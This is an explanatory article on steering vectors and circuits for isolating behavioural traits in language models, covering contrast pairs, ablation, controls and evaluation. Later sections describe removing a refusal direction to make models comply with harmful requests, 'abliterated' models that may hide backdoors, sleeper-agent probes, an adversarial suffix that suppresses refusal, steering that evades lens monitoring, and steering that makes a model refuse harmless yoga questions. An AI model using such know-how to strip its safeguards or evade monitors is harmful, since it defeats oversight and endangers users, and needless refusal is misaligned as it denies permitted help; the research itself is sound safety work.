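# Isolating behavioural traits in language models with steering vectors and circuits

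## How researchers find and change a trait inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models have traits, which are behavioural tendencies that show up across many prompts. A model may refuse dangerous requests, agree with whatever its user believes, or favour one political side. Developers mostly change such traits by putting instructions in the prompt or by training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want.

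Since about 2020, some researchers have studied traits by examining the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They look for a direction, which is a particular way the numbers shift when the trait is present, or a circuit, which is a set of connected parts of the network that carry out the behaviour together. They then change the direction or circuit and check whether the trait changes too. If it does, they can control the trait without retraining the model, and they have some evidence about how the model produces it. The main difficulty is that an intervention can alter the behaviour without isolating the trait, because the numbers that change with the trait may also encode topic, tone or the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

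Most of the current method dates from 2023. Before that, researchers who wanted a steering vector (a list of numbers to add to those the model computes internally) usually searched for one by gradient descent, an optimisation procedure that they had to run again for every vector. In August 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which skips the search and subtracts the numbers the model computes for one prompt from those it computes for another. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named and set out a general programme for reading and controlling concepts inside models. In December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the difference over many examples, and researchers in 2026 still use this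 version as a standard baseline.

### Activations and the residual stream

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, each of which revises it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Just as three numbers mark a point in ordinary space, the 1,600 numbers in an activation from GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, mark a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Lengths, angles and projections work in that space as they do in three dimensions.

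*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path of these lists through the network as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them instead of replacing them, so the activation at any point is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

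This design makes steering possible. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds halfway up is available to all the layers above. The design also explains why researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A trait is therefore more likely to be a mixture of many coordinates than to match a single one.

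### Why a trait might be a direction

The idea is older than large language models. In the 2010s researchers noticed a rough arithmetic in the vectors that networks learn for words. King minus queen is close to man minus woman, as if one fixed vector stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and describe how fragile the early result was. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the items on the usual analogy tests but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

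The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to whatever a network encodes. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, separated it into two properties. Under "composition as addition", a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Under "intensity as scaling", more of a concept means a longer vector pointing the same way. Together they give

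h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where h is the activation, each d is the direction of one concept, and each x is how strongly that concept is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) has a simpler form, a plain sum of one vector per concept. For a concrete picture, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Matterhorn: a single activation can score high on directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and possibly on one for the mountain itself.

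If a trait such as flattery behaves like one of these terms, a researcher can measure it by projecting the activation onto its direction and strengthen it by adding more of its vector. This leaves the other terms unchanged only if their directions are perpendicular to the trait's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that the directions are rarely exactly perpendicular in practice, that they can change between layers or languages, and that the effect of adding more of the vector may level off.

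Hardly anyone now defends the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, because researchers have found exceptions. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is testable only when someone specifies the model, layer, feature and data. So if researchers find a direction for honesty in one model's fifteenth layer, anyone who wants to rely on it elsewhere has to check it again there.

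### Building a steering vector

Researchers start with contrast pairs, inputs that are meant to differ only in the trait. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair, the prompts "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. In one, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and is asked whether it consents. The researchers run the question twice, once ending with the letter for "yes" and once with the letter for "no". Everything before the final letter is identical, so most of what the question contributes cancels when they subtract one run's activations from the other's. A more recent paper, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), uses about 50 pairs for each behaviour. Each pair consists of two versions of the same prompt, one that expresses the behaviour and one that suppresses it.

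Next the researchers run the model on both halves of every pair and record the activations. They have to choose which tokens to record from. Many use the last one because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, the attention mechanism lets each token draw on everything before it. Others average over the whole prompt, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) do in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. The choice matters because concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how the researcher extracts them, as Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a trait.

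The researchers then average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

This vector, v, is called the difference-in-means. Averaging over more pairs removes more of the random variation between them, but it doesn't remove systematic differences between the two sets. The length of v is also a poor guide to how well it will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the size of the gap between the two sets and the quality of the steering.

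Each layer has its own such vector, and researchers usually choose between them by trial. Panickssery and colleagues added each layer's vector in turn and measured the effect on 50 questions that they had held back. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the effect was greatest around layer 13. Lee and colleagues report the same pattern across many studies, including one in which layer 15 of 28 worked best for traits ranging from refusal to sycophancy. A plausible reason is that the first layers represent little beyond the identity of the current token, while the last ones mostly predict the next word. But Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why linear structure is clearest in the middle layers when the existing theory predicts it in the last ones.

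Finally, the researchers add the vector while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reduces the trait. When Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 about a diet of nothing but dessert, adding their sycophancy vector with α = 2 produced a reply calling it a great idea, while α = −2 produced one about sugar and calories. Strengths are hard to compare across papers because papers scale v differently. If v is the raw difference, α = 1 moves the activation by the full gap between the two means. Xenos and colleagues scale v to length 1 and then set α in proportion to the size of the activation they are steering.

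Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall when they steered with large multipliers, so they limited the range. When scoring emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues count only steering strengths at which the text stays above 85% on both fluency and relevance to the prompt.

To remove a direction instead of adding it, researchers use ablation. They divide v by its length to get a unit vector u, measure how far the activation lies along u, and subtract that amount:

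h′ = h − (h·u)u

Steering with a negative α subtracts the same vector from every activation, whether or not the trait is present. Ablation sets each activation's component along u to zero, so the activations that reach the next layer no longer differ in that direction.

### A worked example, and what can go wrong with it

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers. A researcher collects examples with and without some trait and computes the mean activation for each group, shown in the first rows of the table. The difference between the means is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector u.

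| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with the trait | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean without the trait | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Difference v | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Unit vector u | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A new activation h | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h + v (steering, α = 1) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| h − (h·u)u (ablation) | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 |

For the new activation h = (2, 1, 1), the projection h·u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2u, which is (1.2, 0, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, 1, −0.6).

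Suppose the first number encodes the trait and the third encodes formal wording. The examples with the trait used more formal language, perhaps because the same person wrote all of them. Steering raises the trait by 3 and formality by 4, and changing α doesn't change that ratio. Ablation leaves 40% of the trait in place and pushes formality past zero. Both interventions would pass a casual test, because the trait goes up when the researcher adds the vector and down when the researcher ablates it. If the researcher had matched the formality of the two sets, the third number would have been equal in both means, the difference would have been (3, 0, 0), and ablation would have removed only the trait.

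Xenos and colleagues tested almost the same situation with real activations. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and chose examples so that about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. The resulting vector pointed largely in the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.849, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. (In the toy example, the cosine between v and formality is 0.8.) The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. When the researchers subtracted the known topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583.

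Researchers rarely know in advance which confound to subtract, so Xenos and colleagues also tried a filter that needs no topic labels. It compares examples of the target concept with those of other concepts, finds the directions along which the target varies and the others on average do not, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions. This filter scored 0.543 on the skewed data. On the ordinary AxBench data, which had no deliberately added confound, the full method beat plain difference-in-means by 75% to 151%, depending on the model. Some of that gain may come from tuning the filter separately for each concept, but it still suggests that ordinary contrast sets are substantially confounded.

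Like wording and topic, the answer label can be a confound. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether the answer was "A" or "B", so a vector from pairs in which the trait was always "A" would also encode that letter. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all its mistakes fall on one of the two answers, a vector from "wrong" to "right" examples is mostly a vector from one answer to the other. It makes the model favour one label without improving its reasoning. The same thing happened when the direction was extracted by a method other than difference-in-means, which makes sense because the problem is in the examples.

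### Other sources of directions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, and the list of weights is a direction. Results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues cite a small model that learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

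Probes and contrast pairs both start from a concept that a human has picked. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers first take the network apart and then ask what the parts do. The usual objection to treating single neurons as the parts is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few parts, called features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge. The same study found features for sycophancy and deception. But Anthropic reported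 in 2024 that even 13 million features seemed to cover only a small part of what the model had learned.

Researchers can also adjust a vector by gradient descent until the model produces the output they want, an older approach that Turner and colleagues set out to avoid. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand look for the directions at one layer that have the largest effect on a later layer. Their method needs no contrast pairs and takes about 15 passes through the model, but someone still has to find out what each direction does.

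*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes the newest source of directions, the Jacobian lens, which ties each direction to a single word. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. They combined this average with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. The result gives each token in the vocabulary the direction that most increases the model's tendency to say it, now or later. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they removed the part of the activation along the soccer direction and added an equal amount along the rugby direction, the model named rugby.

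The lens is of limited use for studying traits because many concepts do not correspond to a single token. The researchers also used it to analyse ordinary concept vectors, which they built by taking the activation for one concept and subtracting the mean over a hundred others. They split each vector into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but when they swapped concepts using that part alone, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder at equal strength. Most of a steering vector built this way may therefore have little to do with the effect that a researcher cares about. The experiment tested naming things, though, and a trait such as flattery could well behave differently.

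### Circuits and activation patching

A direction shows where the model stores something, and a circuit shows which parts of the network put it there and which respond to it. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study, describes a small example in GPT-2. Certain components write a signal into a three-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and later layers read it and use it to suppress particular items in a list.

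Activation patching is the basic test of such an account. Researchers run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, that lead to different behaviour. They then rerun the base prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one from the source run. If the output shifts towards the source's, that component carried some of the difference. If the output does not change, either the component carried none of the difference or another component compensated for the replacement. Researchers can map a circuit by repeating this across the network, though there are faster ways to find a circuit and several ways to score one.

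Patching also works on a single direction. The researcher replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along u:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·u)u

This is a more natural intervention than adding an arbitrary multiple of v, because the amount along u comes from a real run of the model. However, it does not correct a confounded direction. For example, the toy vector u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) can be used to patch a base of (2, 1, 1) from a source of (7, 0, 1), which differs from the base strongly in the trait but not at all in formality. The patch gives (3.8, 1, 3.4), which transfers about a third of the difference in the trait and raises formality to 3.4, although it was 1 in both runs.

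## What shows that a trait has been isolated

The toy vector in the example above would pass a casual test, even though most of it encoded formal wording. To show that they have isolated a trait, researchers need tests that such a vector would fail. The main ones are sufficiency, necessity, random-direction controls, specificity, coherence of free text, and transfer. Each rules out a different mistake, so a vector that passes one test can still fail another.

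### Adding the direction and removing it

Sufficiency means that adding the direction produces the trait. To test this, the researcher adds the direction on prompts where the model would not normally show the trait and counts how often the trait appears. If it appears more often than it does without the direction, the direction does not merely accompany the trait the way a high thermometer reading accompanies a fever without causing it.

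A direction is necessary for a trait if removing the direction removes the trait. To test this, the researcher ablates the direction while running the model on prompts that normally bring the trait out. If the trait disappears, the model cannot produce it without the direction, at least on those prompts.

A direction can be sufficient for a trait without being necessary. Suppose a model flatters its users through two mechanisms, one that responds to their opinions and one to their work. Adding a vector for the first mechanism would produce flattery, but ablating it would leave the second mechanism intact. A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient. If a researcher ablates the direction that encodes what the user believes, sycophancy falls because the model cannot agree with an opinion it no longer detects. But adding that direction would only change the model's estimate of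 what the user believes, without making the model more inclined to agree.

Several different directions can each be sufficient to produce a trait. In 2024, the LessWrong user jacob g w found that a language model can have multiple steering vectors that all produce very similar behaviour. For the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun studied 36 two-choice datasets in one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and the behaviours that responded to one type of vector tended to respond to the others. Ablating a vector that produces a trait may therefore have much less effect than adding it, because other vectors may produce the trait too.

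### Random vectors of the same length

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change what the model writes. To test whether the particular direction matters, a random-direction control repeats the intervention at the same layer with random vectors of the same length. The lengths must match because longer vectors usually have larger effects.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given trait's direction. The typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 1/64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096. A random vector of length 64 therefore moves an activation only about one unit along the trait's direction, while the trait's steering vector, at the same length, moves it 64 units. If both change the trait equally, the likely cause is general disruption.

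One random vector is too few, since it may be unusually strong or weak. With 19 random vectors, a real vector no better than random would still have a 1 in 20 chance of having the strongest effect.

The random-vector control does not detect confounds. The toy vector for formal wording would easily outperform a random one, because the model does represent formality. Random vectors are also a rather weak baseline, since they mostly point in directions along which a model's activations hardly vary. A stricter control shuffles the activations from the original contrast pairs into two arbitrary groups and uses the difference between those groups, scaled to the same length. This still can't detect a confound. To do that, the researcher has to build a vector for the suspected confound and compare it with the original vector.

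### Other behaviour and free text

Specificity means that changing the direction leaves other behaviour unchanged. The toy vector fails this test, as long as somebody measures formality. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes datasets for a range of secondary behaviours, each with fewer than 1,000 prompts, so that researchers can see what else changed when they steered the target behaviour. A benchmark can only detect side effects that its designers thought of. Closely related traits deserve the most suspicion, since steering a feature for one kind of social bias, for example, sometimes shifts another kind.

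More basically, the steered model must stay coherent. A model that produces gibberish no longer refuses, flatters or lies, so a researcher who counts only those behaviours will record a success. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, warns that steering tends to degrade a model's performance, often severely, and that many papers either don't check for this or check in ways that understate it. It recommends running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text.

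Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A rise after steering means that the intervention has damaged the model's grasp of ordinary language. The measure has a blind spot, though. The model is predicting text that somebody else wrote, so it gets a correct sentence to continue from at every step. When it writes for itself, each odd word becomes part of the context for the next, and small errors can build up. The researcher still has to read or score what the steered model writes.

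### Transfer to new prompts and formats

Transfer means that the effect holds on prompts, tasks and formats unlike those the researcher used to find the vector. An effect that transfers can't depend on features found only in the original examples, such as their layout or answer letters.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) gave early evidence that unreliable steering was a serious problem. Tan and colleagues could not steer some behaviours at all. For others, the vector had no effect on some prompts or pushed the model the wrong way. Vectors could also stop working when the wording of the prompt changed. How well a vector worked depended more on the dataset used to build it than on the choice of model. They concluded that steering vectors in their current form were "not a panacea", and noted that people will need them to produce behaviour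 that a model does not normally show.

This unreliability may not show up in an average. If a vector strengthens a trait on 70 prompts out of 100 and weakens it on the other 30, the average effect may still look strong. A paper that reports only the average leaves out those 30 failures, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the vector in a deployed system.

A steering vector can also fail to transfer between what a model says about itself and what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questionnaires about their appetite for risk and two tasks that required them to take or avoid risks. They used vectors from nine extraction methods and applied each vector at the same strength in both settings. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely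 separate from those that changed the choices in the tasks. A researcher who tested a "risk-taking" vector only on the questionnaires could easily have isolated the way the model talks about risk and learned little about its decisions.

### Sixteen backdoored models

A recent attempt to switch off backdoors shows how much these controls can change a conclusion. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) were worried about "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the direction for refusal so that they agree to almost anything. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Because abliterated models already differ from the originals, a user would struggle to notice if whoever removed the refusals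 had also added a backdoor.

Harabor and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering. They did not want to assume that the user knew the trigger, so they began with a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" (a sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor of this kind). Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. They also found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoor across an entire family of models without breaking the models.

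Given the random controls, the simplest explanation for the partial success in a few models is that pushing a model hard in any direction sometimes disturbs a backdoor. Without those controls, the success could have been mistaken for evidence that the probe direction governs the backdoor. A general direction may still exist, since a failed attempt at steering does not rule one out.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, but it has little practical use, because a user who knew the trigger would already know about the backdoor. It is also unclear what such a direction isolates. Steering against it might suppress the hidden behaviour, or it might only stop later layers from detecting the trigger, in which case the behaviour would remain intact and some other trigger could still produce it.

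Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This is probably because these benchmarks compare only the model's scores for a few letters at one position, and a vector can scramble a paragraph while the right letter still scores highest. Much of the evidence on steering, including Braun's 36 datasets, comes from multiple-choice questions.

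### Reading and writing come apart

Anthropic had used probes to detect sleeper agents, but Harabor and colleagues could not change sleeper agents' behaviour with the same kind of direction. The comparison is loose because the models were different. Still, the different results are unsurprising, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

Suppose that the first number in an activation determines whether the model lies, and that the second number always equals the first but no later layer uses it. A probe that looks only at the second number will predict lies perfectly, but adding to that number will have no effect. Researchers have found a similar result with deception, which they could detect in a model's activations but could not steer.

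The opposite also happens. Nadaf (2026) found this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a large study of function vectors, which are steering vectors for small tasks such as giving a word's antonym. Nadaf built each one as a difference-in-means, subtracting the mean activations on prompts with incorrect worked examples from those on prompts with correct ones. Adding the vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without seeing any examples.

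The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task. In the capital cities task, one template was an ordinary sentence for the model to complete and another looked like a line of code. A vector from one template can be tested on the other seven, which gives 56 pairs per task (8 × 7), 672 per model and 4,032 in total.

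To read the models, Nadaf used the logit lens. This takes the activation at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally follows the last layer, as if the model had to answer at once. The lens needs no training, so it can't invent a pattern in the way that an overly flexible probe might. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if, at some layer, the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time. Steering counted as successful if the steered model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. Across the 72 combinations of task and model, the results were:

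| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Most of the disagreements fell in the bottom left corner, where steering works but the lens fails to read the answer. Nadaf had expected the opposite, with most in the top right. The most extreme case was capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens reached only 5.6% at its best layer.

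Nadaf proposes that a function vector contains an instruction instead of an answer. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable through the lens only around layers 28 to 32, so the model has more than 20 layers to carry out the instruction. When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors themselves, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy produced meaningless fragments such as "aber" and "oman".

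The internal effects of steering depended on the model family. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, one vector for naming the colour of an object raised the lens's accuracy from about 1% to 92%, so the answer could be decoded with the lens after steering. In the Llama and Gemma models, the vectors changed the final output but had almost no effect on the lens's readings at intermediate layers. Anyone who monitored those models with the lens alone would have missed the intervention.

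The gap between reading and writing exists partly because Nadaf's two methods target different things. The lens tests for "Paris", while the vector supplies something closer to "name the capital". A probe trained to recognise the task might well have succeeded where the lens failed. The lens is also known to work poorly on early layers. Both methods worked in 58 of the 72 cases. The study is good evidence that one standard readout can miss a direction that has a strong effect, but much weaker evidence that no readout could detect such directions.

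Nadaf's results on transfer are more encouraging than those of Tan and colleagues. With the vector for opposites, the base Llama model answered correctly 74% of the time on the vector's own template and equally often on the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%. But these tasks have short, definite answers, whereas a trait such as flattery has no single right answer. The accuracies are also the best that Nadaf found across all layers and strengths, and someone who deploys a vector has to choose both in advance.

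### One direction, four tasks

The tests so far rely on the assumption that adding more of a vector produces more of the trait. This is the "intensity as scaling" half of the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail completely.

Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, used gradient descent to search for a single direction v and four strengths. Adding α₁v steers the model towards only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write a reply that another language model judges to be negative in sentiment. Only the length of the vector changes between tasks.

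Ordinary network parts are enough to make this possible. Many networks contain units that output zero below some threshold and rise steadily above it. Three of them, with thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, can be combined as

f(α) = max(0, α − 1) − 2·max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is zero again from α = 3 onwards. A layer with several such combinations could produce different behaviour at different ranges of strength. The design of a network allows this, but that doesn't show that it happens in Hewitt's models.

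The second experiment tests the other half of the hypothesis, "composition as addition", under which adding two steering vectors should give a model that does some of each vector's task. Hewitt found two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer well for a different task, but v₁ + v₂ steers selectively for a third, unrelated task.

Both results complicate the tests above. A vector that is sufficient and specific at one strength may not be at another. An honesty vector and a politeness vector that each pass the tests separately may not make a model both honest and polite when applied together. So one vector can produce different behaviours, depending on its strength and which other vectors are applied, just as several vectors can produce the same behaviour.

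One objection to these vectors is that they are unnatural. Gradient descent is very good at finding strange inputs that exploit a network's quirks, and Hewitt used it to look for such inputs. A difference-in-means vector is computed from the activations that a model produces when it processes ordinary text, so it is more likely to reflect something the model uses.

Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call those vectors more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself odd, and steering with one does not necessarily produce a natural activation. Hewitt also cites several earlier studies in which vectors from gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts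 that such a definition may exist.

The point about performance is the weakest part of this reply, because a vector can steer well and still push the model into states that no real prompt would produce. We could call an intervention natural if it keeps activations within the range that real prompts produce. Activation patching comes closer to meeting that standard than steering does. Adding a large multiple of a difference-in-means vector might well violate it, so the definition would not automatically justify the usual method.

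The experiments also prove that such vectors exist, but not how common they are. Hewitt searched for them, and nobody has shown that the meaning of a vector from ordinary contrast pairs changes with strength. Hewitt does not deny that some directions may be linear, but advises researchers to stop assuming linearity by default and to put the effort into strong evaluations. This seems right even if one finds the vectors artificial, since testing a vector at several strengths takes little work.

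### Predicting whether a vector will work

Since Tan and colleagues traced much of the unreliability to the datasets, later researchers have looked for warning signs in the activations. Braun found two, one of which is disagreement among the contrast pairs. Steering tends to be reliable when the differences from the individual pairs all point roughly the same way as their average, v. If the differences point in many directions, they mostly cancel out in the average, and v may describe something that few of the pairs have in common.

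The other sign is that activations with the trait are separated from those without it along the steering direction. Braun projected both groups onto that direction and found that behaviours with less overlap between the groups were easier to steer. Braun interprets this to mean that vectors become unreliable when the model's representation of a behaviour is too curved or scattered for a single direction to approximate it.

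In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They built each vector from half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. They measured success by the slope of a line showing how much the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. They then compared this slope with four statistics that can be computed without steering.

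| Statistic | What it measures | Correlation with steerability, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the groups relative to the spread within them | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Agreement between each pair's difference and the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How easily a flat boundary separates the two groups after random projection | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the differences really occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

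The best predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio, is simple to compute:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

Earlier work had found that the size of the gap between the two groups is a poor predictor of how well a vector steers. Dividing the gap by the spread appears to make it predictive. The correlation stayed at 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for either the dataset or the layer, so it doesn't merely reflect some datasets or layers being easier than others.

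An experiment on why the ratio works used artificial activations in which the true direction of the trait was known. The ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector lined up with that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This does not show that a high ratio is a sign of isolation, because the background features in the artificial data followed the same distribution in both groups. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the ratio detects confounds.

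A confound can raise the ratio, as the toy vector shows. Suppose each group's activations have a total variance of 10. The confounded vector (3, 0, 4) then has a ratio of 25/20 = 1.25. If the researcher matches the two groups for formality and the variances stay the same, the vector becomes (3, 0, 0) and the ratio falls to 9/20 = 0.45, even though the vector now contains only the trait. A low value is a good reason to collect better contrast pairs, but a high value doesn't show which difference between the groups the vector has captured.

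Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge other limits. Their results are correlations, so an unknown third factor might produce both good separation and good steering. They tested only one way of building vectors and did not check whether the steered models could still write fluently.

Agreement among the contrast pairs behind one vector is informative, but a high cosine between two finished vectors for the same task is weak evidence that each will work where the other does. Transfer has to be tested directly. Nadaf found that the task itself explained 40% to 59% of the variation in how well vectors transferred between templates, and that adding the cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. The best predictor was how well a vector worked on its own template, which correlated with transfer at between 0.80 and 0.93.

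### A checklist for claims of isolation

- What else differs between the two sets of examples? Look for wording, topic, length and the letter or position of the answer.
- Does the trait appear when the researchers add the direction, and does it keep the same character at several strengths?
- Does the trait disappear when they ablate the direction on prompts that normally bring it out?
- How many random vectors of equal length did they try at the same layer, and did the real one beat all of them?
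- Which other behaviours did they measure, and do these include the trait's closest relatives?
- Did anyone read or score the model's free text at the strength that produced the headline result?
- Does the effect survive new wording, a new format, and the move from what the model says about itself to what it does?
- Did they fix the layer and strength before running the final test, or report the best of many?
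- On what share of prompts did the intervention do nothing or backfire?

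## Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons and other dangerous things. Refusal was the first behaviour that a single direction seemed to account for entirely. The original experiments, from 2024, gave strong evidence that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and later work has mostly reproduced these results. The interpretation has changed, however, because researchers found other directions that also control refusal, and the original one probably doesn't represent harm, although many people assumed it did.

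### One direction in each of 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at several token positions. They then kept the vector that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

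Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. They largely stopped refusing when the researchers ablated the direction, and adding the vector instead made them refuse harmless requests as well. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly changed the models' general ability. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school maths problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

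They also had some evidence that a model uses the refusal direction even when researchers don't steer it, which would mean the direction isn't only an artefact of steering. In the smallest Qwen model, they found a string of text that stopped the model from refusing when the string was added to the end of a harmful request. The string lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. This evidence comes from one string in one model.

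Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and warned that the name "refusal direction" only describes what the vector does. They wrote that it might represent harm or danger, or something people have no word for. The two tests could not show what the direction represents or that it was the only one.

### Why other directions can work too

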